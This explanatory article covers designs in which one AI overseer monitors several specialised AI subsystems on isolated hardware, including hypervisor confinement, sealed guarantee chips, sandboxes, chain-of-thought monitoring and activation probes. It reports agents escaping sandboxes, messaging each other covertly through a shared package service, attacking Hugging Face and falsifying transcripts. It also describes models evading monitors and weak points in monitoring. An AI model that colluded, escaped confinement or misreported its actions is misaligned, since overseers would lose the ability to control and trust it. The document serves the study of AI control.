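# One AI overseer for several specialised AI systems on separate hardware: how the design works and how it fails

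## What the arrangement is and why anyone would build it

In a single-overseer architecture, one AI system supervises several others. This overseer monitors what the others do, issues verdicts on it, and can block an action or stop the system that proposed it. The supervised systems, called subsystems, are specialised AI systems with narrow jobs, such as planning, writing code or reading images. Each subsystem runs on isolated hardware, meaning a processor with its own memory that can reach other parts of the system only through channels controlled from outside the subsystem. The design has no settled name, and its parts come from work on multi-agent software, computer security and AI safety.

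A port is a monitored channel through which a subsystem receives inputs or sends outputs. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a design proposal for confining AI models, uses the word this way and requires control over every port visible to a model. A gate is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. The alternative is to review the action afterwards, which can find damage and sometimes undo it.

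### An example with four subsystems

Suppose an online shop uses four subsystems to manage its customer accounts. A planner breaks each request into steps. A code writer turns a step into a program or a database query, a database agent runs the queries, and a message sender writes to customers. Each subsystem runs on its own accelerator (a processor built for running neural networks), and the overseer runs on a fifth machine.

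A manager types a request to delete every account unused for three years and to tell the owners. The deletion then goes through these steps.

1. The planner sends the code writer a task through its port: write a query that selects the idle accounts.
2. The code writer returns a query with the date comparison the wrong way round, so that it selects the accounts customers have used recently.
3. The database agent proposes to delete everything the query selects. Its accelerator has no connection to the database, so the proposal is still only text at an output port.
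4. The gate holds the proposal and copies it to the overseer, together with the manager's request and whatever other records the designers chose to supply.
5. The overseer returns a verdict: allow, block, or refer to a person.
6. If the verdict is "allow", the gate forwards the command and the accounts disappear. If it is "block", the gate discards the command and sends a refusal back to the database agent.

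The code writer made an ordinary mistake, and no attack was involved. An overseer that read the deletion command but not the manager's request would have found nothing odd. If the command had been reviewed after it ran instead of at the gate, the shop could have restored the accounts from a backup, but the message sender would already have told active customers that their accounts were gone.

The overseer can be wrong in two ways. The miss rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions that it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. The table uses an invented example with 10,000 proposals, 100 of them wrong, and an overseer with a 10% miss rate and a 2% false alarm rate.

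| | Overseer allows the action | Overseer flags the action |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or wrong (100) | Miss: 10 | Correct flag: 90 |
| Harmless (9,900) | Correct pass: 9,702 | False alarm: 198 |

Neither rate means much without the other, since an overseer that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. The rates also have different denominators. Harmless actions are so much more common that, even with a false alarm rate of 2%, they make up more than two thirds of the 288 flagged actions in the table. A miss rate holds only for the kind of mistake tested, so an overseer that catches 90 crude errors in 100 may do far worse on reversed date comparisons.

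### Judging the work and assigning it

In the shop, the planner decides what happens next and the overseer only judges. Multi-agent software often has a different kind of model at its centre, an orchestrator, which hands out the work. The two roles are easy to confuse because *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives "supervisor" and "manager" as other names for an orchestrator. The orchestrator it describes splits up a task, picks a worker for each piece, gives each worker the context it needs and assembles the results. Its closest function to oversight is error handling, which means retrying a task when a worker fails or sending it elsewhere. That doesn't cover a database agent that deletes the wrong accounts without any sign of failure.

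Some systems use one model both to plan the work and to check it. *Mozi* (2026), a system for drug discovery, has a supervisor that acts as "central planner and constraint monitor". After each step, the supervisor evaluates whether the work is complete, and it replans if a step has failed. The supervisor relies on a self-correction prompt for this evaluation, with no separate critic, so the model that made the plan also assesses its progress.

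At the other end, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes the Station, a multi-agent research environment. An agent that becomes Supervisor there can no longer submit experiments or papers, and its instructions forbid it from proposing its own research directions. It reviews the other agents' proposals and meets with them regularly to check on progress. This is a judge's role, but its purpose is to keep agents committed to a proposal for at least 60 ticks of the environment's clock, not to prevent harm.

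The distinction matters because much of the evidence on one model watching several others comes from orchestrators, and it is hard to say whether that evidence overstates or understates how well a separate overseer would work. An orchestrator holds the state of the whole task, so it may notice a reversed query that an outside judge with less context would pass. But it also wrote the plan, so if it misread the manager's request at the start, it will check the result against the same misreading. The duties of the two roles also get mixed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats shutdown as a core capability of the orchestrator, which should signal its sub-agents to stop whenever it is shut down. As a fallback, the paper recommends time limits so that sub-agents that lose their orchestrator stop on their own.

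### The case for narrow parts

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives two reasons to use a separate overseer instead of having each subsystem check itself. The practical reason is that building monitoring into every agent takes more resources and protects unevenly. The more fundamental reason is that a single agent sees only its own part of the conversation, so it cannot detect a threat that exists only at the level of the system. In the shop, the database agent might export a customer list, and the message sender might email an attachment to an outside address. Both actions are routine, and only something that sees both would notice that the attachment is the customer list.

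The argument for using specialised subsystems instead of one general system owes most to Eric Drexler. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a model he called comprehensive AI services, in which AI systems perform tasks such as translating, steering cars and searching for better network designs. Drexler argued that if the range of tasks widens to include developing new services, the whole collection will be as general as any artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be, without any one component being an agent that pursues its own goals in the world. He meant this both as a description of how developers already work and as advice to keep working that way.

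The safety argument depends on separate services checking one another independently. They can propose and criticise, test one another and compete, but Drexler held that these checks are independent only if the AI systems are diverse. In the older picture of superintelligent agents, shared knowledge and objectives would make several agents "effectively equivalent", so a second agent would add no check on the first. Drexler accepted that the services model would still carry risks. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

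Drexler later added an economic argument in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025). The compute needed to train a model grows roughly with its number of parameters times the amount of training text. The best amount of text also grows with the number of parameters, so the compute rises with the square of the model's size. Drexler calculated that the compute for one model of 500 billion parameters could train 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 models of 5 billion. This calculation covers only compute. Specialised models also need experts to choose the data and evaluate the results, and something to coordinate them. He gave these needs as the reasons specialisation had achieved little so far. He also warned that a model specialised in orchestration could direct enormous resources while having few capabilities itself.

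Language models turned out to be far more general than Drexler had expected in 2019, and a later version of his idea, *The Open Agency Model*, no longer depends on the parts being narrow. It divides a large task among roles. Generative models produce many plans, critics help people choose among them, other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and monitors watch the results and prompt revisions. This division of labour "does not imply division of competence", so a large general model could fill any or all of the roles. The shop's four subsystems could therefore be four copies of one model with different instructions. That would still count as an open agency, but the case for the arrangement would be weaker because copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes.

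A second mismatch is that the open agency model calls for several diverse, independent monitors. A single overseer has the advantage of seeing everything at once, but Drexler's argument for dividing up the work applies equally to the judging, so citing him in support of one central overseer uses only half of his argument.

davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, proposed a stricter version in December 2022. (davidad is the name under which David Dalrymple writes.) His design separates three activities: learning a model of the world and finding out what people want, planning against that model, and acting in real time. Before anyone deploys a plan, a formally verified program has to establish high-confidence bounds on how it performs, relative to the world-model and a list of safety requirements. AI may speed that program up but cannot affect whether its answers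 are correct. The gate in this design is a proof, where the shop has a model's opinion. The proof is only as good as the world-model, since an error there would mislead planner and checker alike, and davidad's protection against this is to use a large class of models in place of a single one. He counted on several hypotheses that nobody had established, among them that people could understand such a world-model as well as they understand existing science. In March 2024 he marked the draft as largely outdated by Safeguarded AI, his later research programme.

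### Soares's objection and the reply

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued against the division into services in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He thinks that either the separate parts "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and are irrelevant, or one of them contains enough AGI to bring with it the whole alignment problem of getting a very capable system to pursue what its makers intend. He addressed this argument to an imaginary Eric Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one. The argument rests on his expectation of a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly generalise to new domains but its good behaviour does not. He added that developers elsewhere would build undivided systems, which would end the world before people with narrow tools could prevent it.

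In the discussion under davidad's post, one commenter accepted the second half of the dilemma, saying that the planning stage is the part with "enough AGI" in it and that formal specifications and model-checking point that stage at the right objective. The commenter also more or less accepted the charge of avoiding the central problem, if that problem is to build a system to which humanity would happily defer forever. On that reading, the architecture is a compromise that short timelines and the lack of a better theory make reasonable. Another commenter thought this definition of the central problem demanded too much. For him, the problem was to build something that gains whatever new understanding an impressive task requires without killing anyone, and he suspected that proposals of this kind move the source of large effects from one part of the system to another. A further reply defended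 Drexler on different grounds, arguing that the services model never assumed limited intelligence and instead claims that collusion among highly capable systems breaks down easily under conditions that are natural to set up.

The first of these replies doesn't help the shop much, because it depends on formal proof and the shop's overseer is a trained model that sometimes misses problems. If the planner became capable enough to worry Soares, the overseer would have to judge plans whose flaws it might be unable to recognise. The reply about collusion applies better to the shop, but two models can make the same error without cooperating. The first half of the dilemma matters little to a business, since a database agent that closes the right accounts is worth having even if it is irrelevant to the fate of the world. Soares's argument seems strong against using the arrangement to control very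 powerful AI, but rather weak against using it to run four present-day agents.

### What exists and what is only on paper

Some systems use a central model to direct specialised agents on real work. *Mozi* has a production mode that limits each worker to the tools its role requires, so a research worker, for instance, cannot start expensive simulations. Each worker has its own instructions and context window (the text a model can take into account at once), which separates the workers by software rather than by processor.

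Monitors are common too. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers often regard monitoring and intervention tools as an essential part of a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A dedicated monitor for many agents exists at least as a prototype. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* evaluates one version of a design that can flag, clean up or block messages between agents, or pass them to a person. *3D Guard-Layer* (2025) instead describes five guard agents around one primary AI system.

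The evidence for gates is mixed. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports a working gate in the kernel, the protected core of an operating system, that controls agents' tool calls (requests to run an outside program). The gate covers 43 of the 59 paths its developers counted, and they list six as still open. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded AI Agent Systems at the Edge* (2026) proposes a simpler gate, made of fixed rules with no AI, that would stop an agent from overheating a boiler or moving a robot arm too far. Its evaluation is conceptual, with no measurements.

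The hardware is the least developed part. Guillotine is a proposal, and the *2026 Singapore Consensus* lists designing efficient hardware safety mechanisms and integrating them into computing infrastructure as future work.

No published research system appears to combine several specialised subsystems on separate processors, monitored ports, a gate on every action, and one overseer that judges the work without assigning it. A company may have built such a system without describing it in a paper. Sentinel Agents comes closest on the overseer's role. Guillotine comes closest on the hardware, but it relies on a detector outside its design to make the judgements.

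## Running each subsystem on its own hardware

The shop's overseer runs on a fifth machine so that none of the four subsystems can alter it. According to *Airlock* (2026), a design for confining AI agents, a supervisor's controls are only as strong as its isolation from the agent, because an agent that takes over its supervisor can bypass the policy or change the logs. Designs differ in how much hardware the supervisor and agent share, and Guillotine is among the most detailed proposals for reducing the shared hardware.

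### How Guillotine confines a model

A hypervisor is software that runs other programs, called guests, inside virtual machines and controls what they can reach. On an ordinary processor, the hypervisor and its guests take turns on the same cores, and each leaves traces in the caches and in the circuits that predict the next instruction. A guest can sometimes use those traces to work out what the hypervisor has been doing, a leak known as a side channel. Mickens and colleagues want to keep a malicious model from studying the system that confines it, so they give the hypervisor its own processor cores.

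Once the machine has started, model cores run only the model and hypervisor cores run only the hypervisor. Each group has its own memory and caches. No wires lead from a model core to the hypervisor's memory, so the model cannot read that memory whatever its software does. Only hypervisor cores can use the control buses, which let them pause a model core, inspect and change its state, step through its program one instruction at a time, erase leftover data from its caches or cut its power. A private bus lets the hypervisor read and write the model's memory, but only while the model core is halted.

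A hypervisor core can also lock the model's memory so that the model cannot create new executable code or overwrite its existing code. This is meant to prevent the model from rewriting its own program to improve itself. The shop's code writer could still work under this lock, because its queries are text that another machine runs.

A model core has no direct connection to any device outside its own memory. If the database agent wanted to delete accounts, the request would go through these steps:

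1. The hypervisor has already given the model a port for the database connection. The port corresponds to an address in a region of memory that both sides can use.
2. The model core writes the details of its request in the shared region. Writing to the port's address sends an interrupt, a signal that demands attention, to a hypervisor core.
3. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it is "reasonable", contacts the device itself.
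4. The hypervisor core puts the result in the shared region and interrupts the model core.

A filter limits how often a model can interrupt, so a flood of requests cannot paralyse the hypervisor.

The model also reaches graphics processors (GPUs) through ports, so the hypervisor would have to relay the model's requests to them. GPUs do most of the computation when a large model runs, but Mickens and colleagues don't estimate how much this relaying would slow the model down. They describe the separation in detail only for ordinary processor cores, and they leave open whether a detector that needs GPUs would get its own.

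Administrators load the hypervisor and the model from a control console, a machine with its own wiring to the hypervisor cores. Before sending a model, the console requires remote attestation, cryptographic proof that the receiving machine contains genuine Guillotine chips and runs a valid copy of the hypervisor. The design also calls for tamper-evident hardware and regular human inspections, because a model might persuade a technician to modify the machine. Inspectors would have to look for both added equipment and damage to existing equipment.

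The console can then put the model under one of six levels of isolation.

| Level | What the model can do | State of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | Use its ports, under the usual monitoring | Running |
| 2. Probation | Use its ports with extra restrictions or logging | Running |
| 3. Severed | Use no ports | Model cores stay on so that the hypervisor can examine them |
| 4. Offline | Nothing | All cores off, network and power cables disconnected but reusable |
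| 5. Decapitation | Nothing | As offline, but someone must replace the damaged cables |
| 6. Immolation | Nothing | Cores, cables and cooling destroyed, for example by fire or flooding |

Seven administrators share control of the console. Any three can move the system to a stricter level, but moving it to a looser one takes five. Three administrators can therefore lock the model down and keep it locked, since the other four are too few to loosen the level. Mickens and colleagues chose these numbers to protect against a model that has manipulated some of the administrators. The hypervisor software can tighten the level on its own but can never loosen it. If the console and a hypervisor core stop receiving each other's regular signals, the system goes offline.

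These rules make false alarms more disruptive. If the shop moved to a stricter level after every flag, it would take five people to undo the change for each of the 198 false alarms in the earlier example. The shop would also need a fallback controller to keep working in the meantime.

Guillotine is also designed around a single model. Each hypervisor identifies itself when it opens a network connection and refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors, so that models cannot improve one another. If every subsystem in the shop had its own Guillotine, the planner could not send the code writer a task directly. The shop would have to put a relay between them, probably the gate, or run all four subsystems under one hypervisor, where a single flaw would expose all four.

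### What the design has to trust

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. In Guillotine, it includes the hypervisor software, the special chips, the physical safeguards and a misbehaviour detector. The administrators are only partially trusted, which is why they vote.

Guillotine supplies the detector with observations of the model and carries out its verdicts, but the design doesn't specify how the detector reaches them. Mickens and colleagues list compatible techniques, from filters on a model's inputs and outputs to methods that change its internal activity while it computes, and they think the best choice depends on the model. In a single-overseer architecture, the overseer would replace the detector, so the trusted computing base would include any flaws in the overseer's judgement.

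Mickens and colleagues also want the hypervisor software to be simple enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They cite two earlier projects, seL4 and mC2, that have produced such proofs. But they make the detector part of that software. If the detector is a large language model, nobody knows how to write the proof, and their paper opens by observing that such models are opaque to the people who build them. Even if the code that carries out the model's verdicts were proven correct, only test results would support the verdicts themselves.

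A small monitor can also depend on a much larger body of software beneath it. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) presents a system that keeps users' data apart when several people use the same language model service. Its monitor is only 5,600 lines of code and runs in its own virtual machine, but the basic version relies on the underlying operating system and hypervisor to keep that virtual machine isolated. A second version avoids relying on them by using confidential computing, in which the processor hides a virtual machine's memory from the software that hosts it. The operator then has to trust the processor's manufacturer to have built that protection correctly.

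Mickens and colleagues published no prototype or measurements of Guillotine, and none appear to have followed as of October 2026. Nobody knows how much relaying requests would slow the system, or whether the separation would hold against a capable model.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

davidad, whose formally verified gate the previous section described, also came up with the idea behind flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and everything outside. The aim is to let a developer prove to a regulator or a rival state how it has used its chips, for instance that it trained no model above some amount of compute, without revealing the model.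 The guarantee processor could also enforce such a rule by blocking the chip.

If someone opens the enclosure, a tamper response erases the secret keys and, optionally, disables the AI chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The version most useful to the shop is the interlock. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes it as a component on the only path for data and instructions into the AI chip. An interlock doesn't need information about how the chip works inside. It can encrypt whatever leaves the chip so that only approved recipients can read it. In the shop, this could ensure that the database agent's output was readable only at the gate.

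Petrie and Aarne estimate what the encryption would cost on Nvidia's H100, a chip capable of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. They assume 75 operations per byte, so for a connection that carries *B* bytes per second:

share of computing power = 75 × *B* / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

The ordinary connection to the rest of the server carries about 128 billion bytes per second, giving roughly 0.5%. The fast links between AI chips carry 900 billion, giving about 3%, and the chip's own memory traffic of 3 trillion gives about 11%. The shop's subsystems exchange short texts, so encrypting them at the port would add almost no overhead. The larger figures matter for sending a chip's internal signals to an overseer elsewhere.

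A guarantee processor would work better as a gate than as an overseer. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it should be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so it would need about half a percent of the chip's computing power. That is enough to check calculations and control where data goes, but probably too little to run an overseer close in size to the models it judges.

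As of April 2025, a flexHEG prototype could measure an accelerator's power use, but the full design had not been built. Sealed enclosures that respond to tampering are well established for small cryptographic processors, and four such devices on sale had the highest US certification. AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne think a nation state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. This is a serious weakness for chips that have to enforce a treaty, but a much smaller one for the shop, whose database agent would have to persuade a person to open a case.

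### A guard layer stacked on the chip

*3D Guard-Layer* puts the overseer in a second layer of silicon, stacked with the AI chip it monitors. The design is meant for edge devices such as cars and drones, which process data on the spot and may lose their network connection. The guard layer reads the AI chip's temperature, power and activity sensors through vertical connections. It also runs backup models that can take over if the main one is compromised. In one variant, several AI chips sit on a common silicon base that contains the guard layer and connects to all of them. This variant is the closest hardware counterpart to one overseer with several subsystems, although the paper gives little detail on how a single guard layer would divide its monitoring among the chips.

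A drawback of stacking chips in one package is that they share heat and normally a power supply, so one electrical fault could disable both the AI and its guard. An event that makes supposedly separate parts fail together is called a common cause. The guard also depends partly on sensors that belong to the chip it is checking.

The paper gives only cost estimates, with no built chip or detection results. The added manufacturing cost ranges from 3.75% for more expensive devices to nearly 60% for the cheapest. Three of the four layouts need no connections drilled through the AI chip. For the fourth, the paper estimates that 100,000 such connections would take up 0.47% of the smallest chip considered, which measures 150 square millimetres. That figure matches the cross-section of the connections alone. At the paper's assumed spacing of 10 micrometres, they would spread over 10 square millimetres,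 or nearly 7% of the chip, though some of the space between them might still be usable.

### Ordinary software sandboxes

Most confinement of AI agents today relies on software. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, sorts the methods by where the security boundary lies. A container gives each program its own view of files and processes but shares the host's kernel, so a fault in the kernel can expose every container on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel but still shares the physical processor with other software on the machine. *SideKernel* reports anecdotally that most users of AI coding agents run no sandbox at all.

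Software sandboxes do have the advantage that people have built and measured them. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment that uses gVisor, a program that intercepts every request a container makes to the host's kernel. With gVisor, opening a network connection took about 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, while the AI model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Sequential file reads took about 20 to 40% longer, but this hardly affected the agents because they spent most of their time waiting for the model.

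Those figures measure speed and don't show whether the sandbox would contain an agent. *Airlock* cites cases of agents escaping from containers and virtual machines, and earlier research that found vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code.

Confidential computing can strengthen a virtual machine, but it would make more sense to use it for the overseer and leave the subsystems open to inspection. *RealmEye* (2026), which deals with confidential virtual machines on Arm processors, points out that the hardware keeps the hypervisor out of the guest's memory. A hypervisor that inspects guests from outside therefore can't detect an attacker who breaks in through the guest's network services. An operator who ran the shop's subsystems in confidential machines would hide them from the overseer.

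The table compares the four approaches by what the watcher and the watched still have in common.

| | Guillotine | flexHEG with an interlock | Stacked guard layer | Container on one host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | Separate | Separate | Separate | Shared |
| Memory | Separate, except for one region for requests | Separate, though the watcher may read the AI chip's memory | Not specified | Shared, with software dividing it |
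| Power and heat | Same machine, no separate supply specified | Same enclosure | Same package | Same machine |
| Firmware and system software | Separate hypervisor | Separate, unless the watcher reuses a component already on the board | Not specified | Same kernel |
| Network | Model can reach it only through the hypervisor | AI chip can reach it only through the interlock | Guard can work without it | Same connection, with filters |
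| Built and measured | No | Power-measuring prototype only, as of April 2025 | No, estimates only | Yes, for speed |

### What separation prevents

If the hardware works as intended and has no flaw to exploit, a subsystem cannot change the overseer's program, read its memory or erase its logs, however capable the subsystem is. Separate hardware also protects the overseer from ordinary mistakes. If a code-writing subsystem filled its own memory with garbage, it would crash, but the overseer would keep running.

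Separation can also prevent subsystems from exchanging messages that the overseer never sees. On separate processors, the planner and the code writer share no cache or memory where they could leave signals for each other. If every wire between them passes through a monitored port, every message can at least be inspected.

Hardware isolation would not stop the reversed date comparison from the earlier example, because it is a well-formed query that arrives at a permitted port from the subsystem that is supposed to send it. In Guillotine, a hypervisor core forwards a request if it is reasonable, but no arrangement of cores and buses can determine whether deleting these particular accounts is reasonable. The same is true of the customer list that leaves as an email attachment. The hardware can guarantee that the overseer sees the message, but the outcome then depends on the overseer's judgement.

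Separate chips also offer little protection against a flaw that all of them contain. If every machine in the shop runs the same hypervisor software, one bug can defeat every boundary. As a partial remedy for guarantee processors, Petrie and Aarne suggest buying three from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on each and using the majority result. They note that this might make it easier for a single compromised processor to sabotage the chip. Majority voting would catch a hidden defect in one manufacturer's product, but three processors that run the same faulty rule will all give the same wrong answer.

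### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The clearest evidence of what happens when isolation fails comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software security flaws. During the tests, agents running on those models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

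METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages, far more than three people could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small fraction of the communication. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt about the scale.

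The isolation that failed was implemented in software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. OpenAI's technical report adds that each run had its own container and that the company controlled network access separately. Some runs had no internet access, while others needed limited browsing or the ability to install software. The agents installed software through one shared copy of a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. METR understands that this service was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate.

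Giving each agent its own processor would not have closed this channel, because the agents had permission to use the service. It might have limited what they could do later, when some of them escaped their sandboxes. The shop's customer database is the same kind of shared service, where one subsystem can store a note that another reads. To keep the subsystems apart, the shop would have to give each one a separate view of the database or have the overseer read what they write there.

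The incident did not test the whole single-overseer arrangement, because the models ran without the automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. An overseer that relied on those transcripts would have been misinformed about some actions, which is a good reason to keep the log at the port, outside the agent's control.

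OpenAI had warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which investigators traced to evaluation agents communicating through the package service. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI removed credentials, restricted the service and rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

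## What the overseer can see

On isolated hardware, every message from a subsystem passes through a port, where the gate can copy it for the overseer. Designers can also send the overseer the subsystem's written reasoning, the numbers it computes internally, sensor readings from its processor, or a summary of any of these. These signals differ greatly in how much data they contain and how easily they mislead.

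### Inputs and outputs

Inputs and outputs show what a subsystem received and what it proposes to do. A subsystem cannot falsify the log at its port. Sending text also takes little bandwidth. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes up about 4 bytes as text, so a model writing 50 tokens a second produces about 200 bytes a second.

In the shop, the overseer can see the reversed date comparison in the query if it also has the manager's request. An output can still mislead the overseer if it refers to something the overseer doesn't have. If the database agent proposes to "delete every account in list 7", the overseer needs the contents of list 7 as well as the command.

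OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of the company's flagship model, compares monitors that see only actions, only written reasoning, or both. Its tests indicate that many highly destructive actions look bad enough for a monitor to flag them without seeing any reasoning. Subtler misbehaviour is harder to identify from actions alone, because a deliberate failure and an honest mistake can produce the same output. The shop's overseer can block a wrong query without knowing which it is, but the engineers would want to know before they let the code writer continue.

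### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can reveal a mistake before it becomes an action. If the code writer notes that it will "select accounts with a login after the cutoff date", the overseer can see the reversal. Reasoning is text, so it is as easy to send as the output, but reading it takes computing power. OpenAI runs a monitor over the inputs, reasoning and actions of all Astra traffic that involves tools, which it says uses significant compute.

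This signal is the subsystem's own account of its work, so it may leave out what determined the answer. On *MonitorBench*, a benchmark cited in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitors did worse when a planted hint mainly affected the final answer than when an extra condition shaped the intermediate steps. Similarly, in an OpenAI test on health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning looked independent of that opinion.

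*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. One is that the model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex work. Recent measurements suggest that this is becoming less true.

### The decline measured in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on September 3, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, meaning that a monitor is less able to work out what Astra did from the signals it receives. OpenAI adds that its concern about Astra evading monitors rests largely on tests that instructed the model to do so, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But monitorability also fell in tests that didn't ask the model to hide anything.

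Those ordinary tests took three forms. In some, the testers changed one thing in the task, such as adding a hint, and asked the monitor whether the change had influenced the answer. In others, the monitor had to identify the steps the model had taken, for instance which theorem it used in a proof. The rest asked about a property of the result, such as whether the model had exploited a flaw in the way a coding task was scored. OpenAI summarised the results with a measure that combines both kinds of error:

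score = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false alarm rate)

The shop's overseer, with a 10% miss rate and a 2% false alarm rate, would score 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.88. An overseer that blocked everything would score zero.

Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths, whether the monitor saw only the reasoning or everything. Most of the difference came from Astra writing less, and sometimes nothing. The difference shrank when Astra reasoned at greater length, but remained in a few tests. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned the hints it had used. Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than those that saw only actions.

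The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured how much Astra can do without writing anything down. Astra solved half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result. It also found Astra's reasoning more compressed than Sol's, though generally still understandable. It didn't test whether Astra escapes monitoring, but OpenAI's tests found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to, though far less often when the monitor also sees its actions.

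The cause is uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's reasoning during training. Such pressure, for example from training a subsystem on its overseer's verdicts, could teach a model to write reasoning that merely passes inspection. The model's architecture is another possible cause. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which send data through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. They mostly worried that other companies might follow Astra's example and take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain one of the changes it measured, Astra's greater control over what its reasoning looks like.

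Written reasoning is useful to the shop's overseer, but it would be unwise to allow an action just because the reasoning contains nothing suspicious. A capable model may not write down a step as small as a date comparison. The overseer has a good reason to block the query if the reasoning mentions the wrong comparison, but when the reasoning is short or empty, it learns very little and has to judge by the query alone.

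### Internal activations

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. They exist whether or not the model writes down its reasoning. The cost of moving them depends on how many layers the overseer wants. The following figures are illustrative, for a model with 80 layers that each produce 8,192 numbers per token, at 2 bytes per number:

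80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes per token

| Signal | Per token | Per second, at 50 tokens a second | Per day of continuous work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 bytes | 200 bytes | 17 MB |
| Activations of one layer | 16 KB | 0.8 MB | 71 GB |
| Activations of all 80 layers | 1.3 MB | 66 MB | 5.7 TB |

The full set is more than 300,000 times as large as the text, but 66 MB a second is a small load for a server. The ordinary connection to an H100, described in the previous section, carries about 128 GB a second. The load becomes serious when a model handles many requests at once, since 1,000 requests would use about half of that connection. Long inputs are also a problem, because a model reads much faster than it writes. A document of 100,000 tokens would produce about 131 GB of activations across all the layers in a short time.

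Copying one layer seems to use very little of the subsystem's time and memory. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured this on a model with 7 billion parameters. The captured data took up between 4 and 41 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte), depending on the length of the text. When the model handled one request at a time, copying added no measurable delay to a computation that took about 26 milliseconds. The measurement didn't include sending the data to another machine. In Guillotine, sending it would be awkward because the hypervisor can read a model's memory only while the model core is halted.

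Nobody can read raw activations directly, so an overseer needs a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise some property in them. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activations *x* by a list of learned weights *w* and averages the results over all *n* tokens:

score = (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n*

If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. The probe could run on the subsystem's own processor and send out a single number, which would remove the bandwidth problem. The overseer would then have to trust a number computed on the machine it is supposed to check.

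#### What probes have achieved

The most practical evidence comes from Google DeepMind, which uses probes in its public Gemini products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with language models that read the same requests as text. The table shows some of their results. In the long prompts, the request was buried in up to a million tokens of code, and in the conversations, the harmful purpose emerged only over several turns.

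| | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, conversations | False alarms, ordinary short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.05% |
| Improved probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

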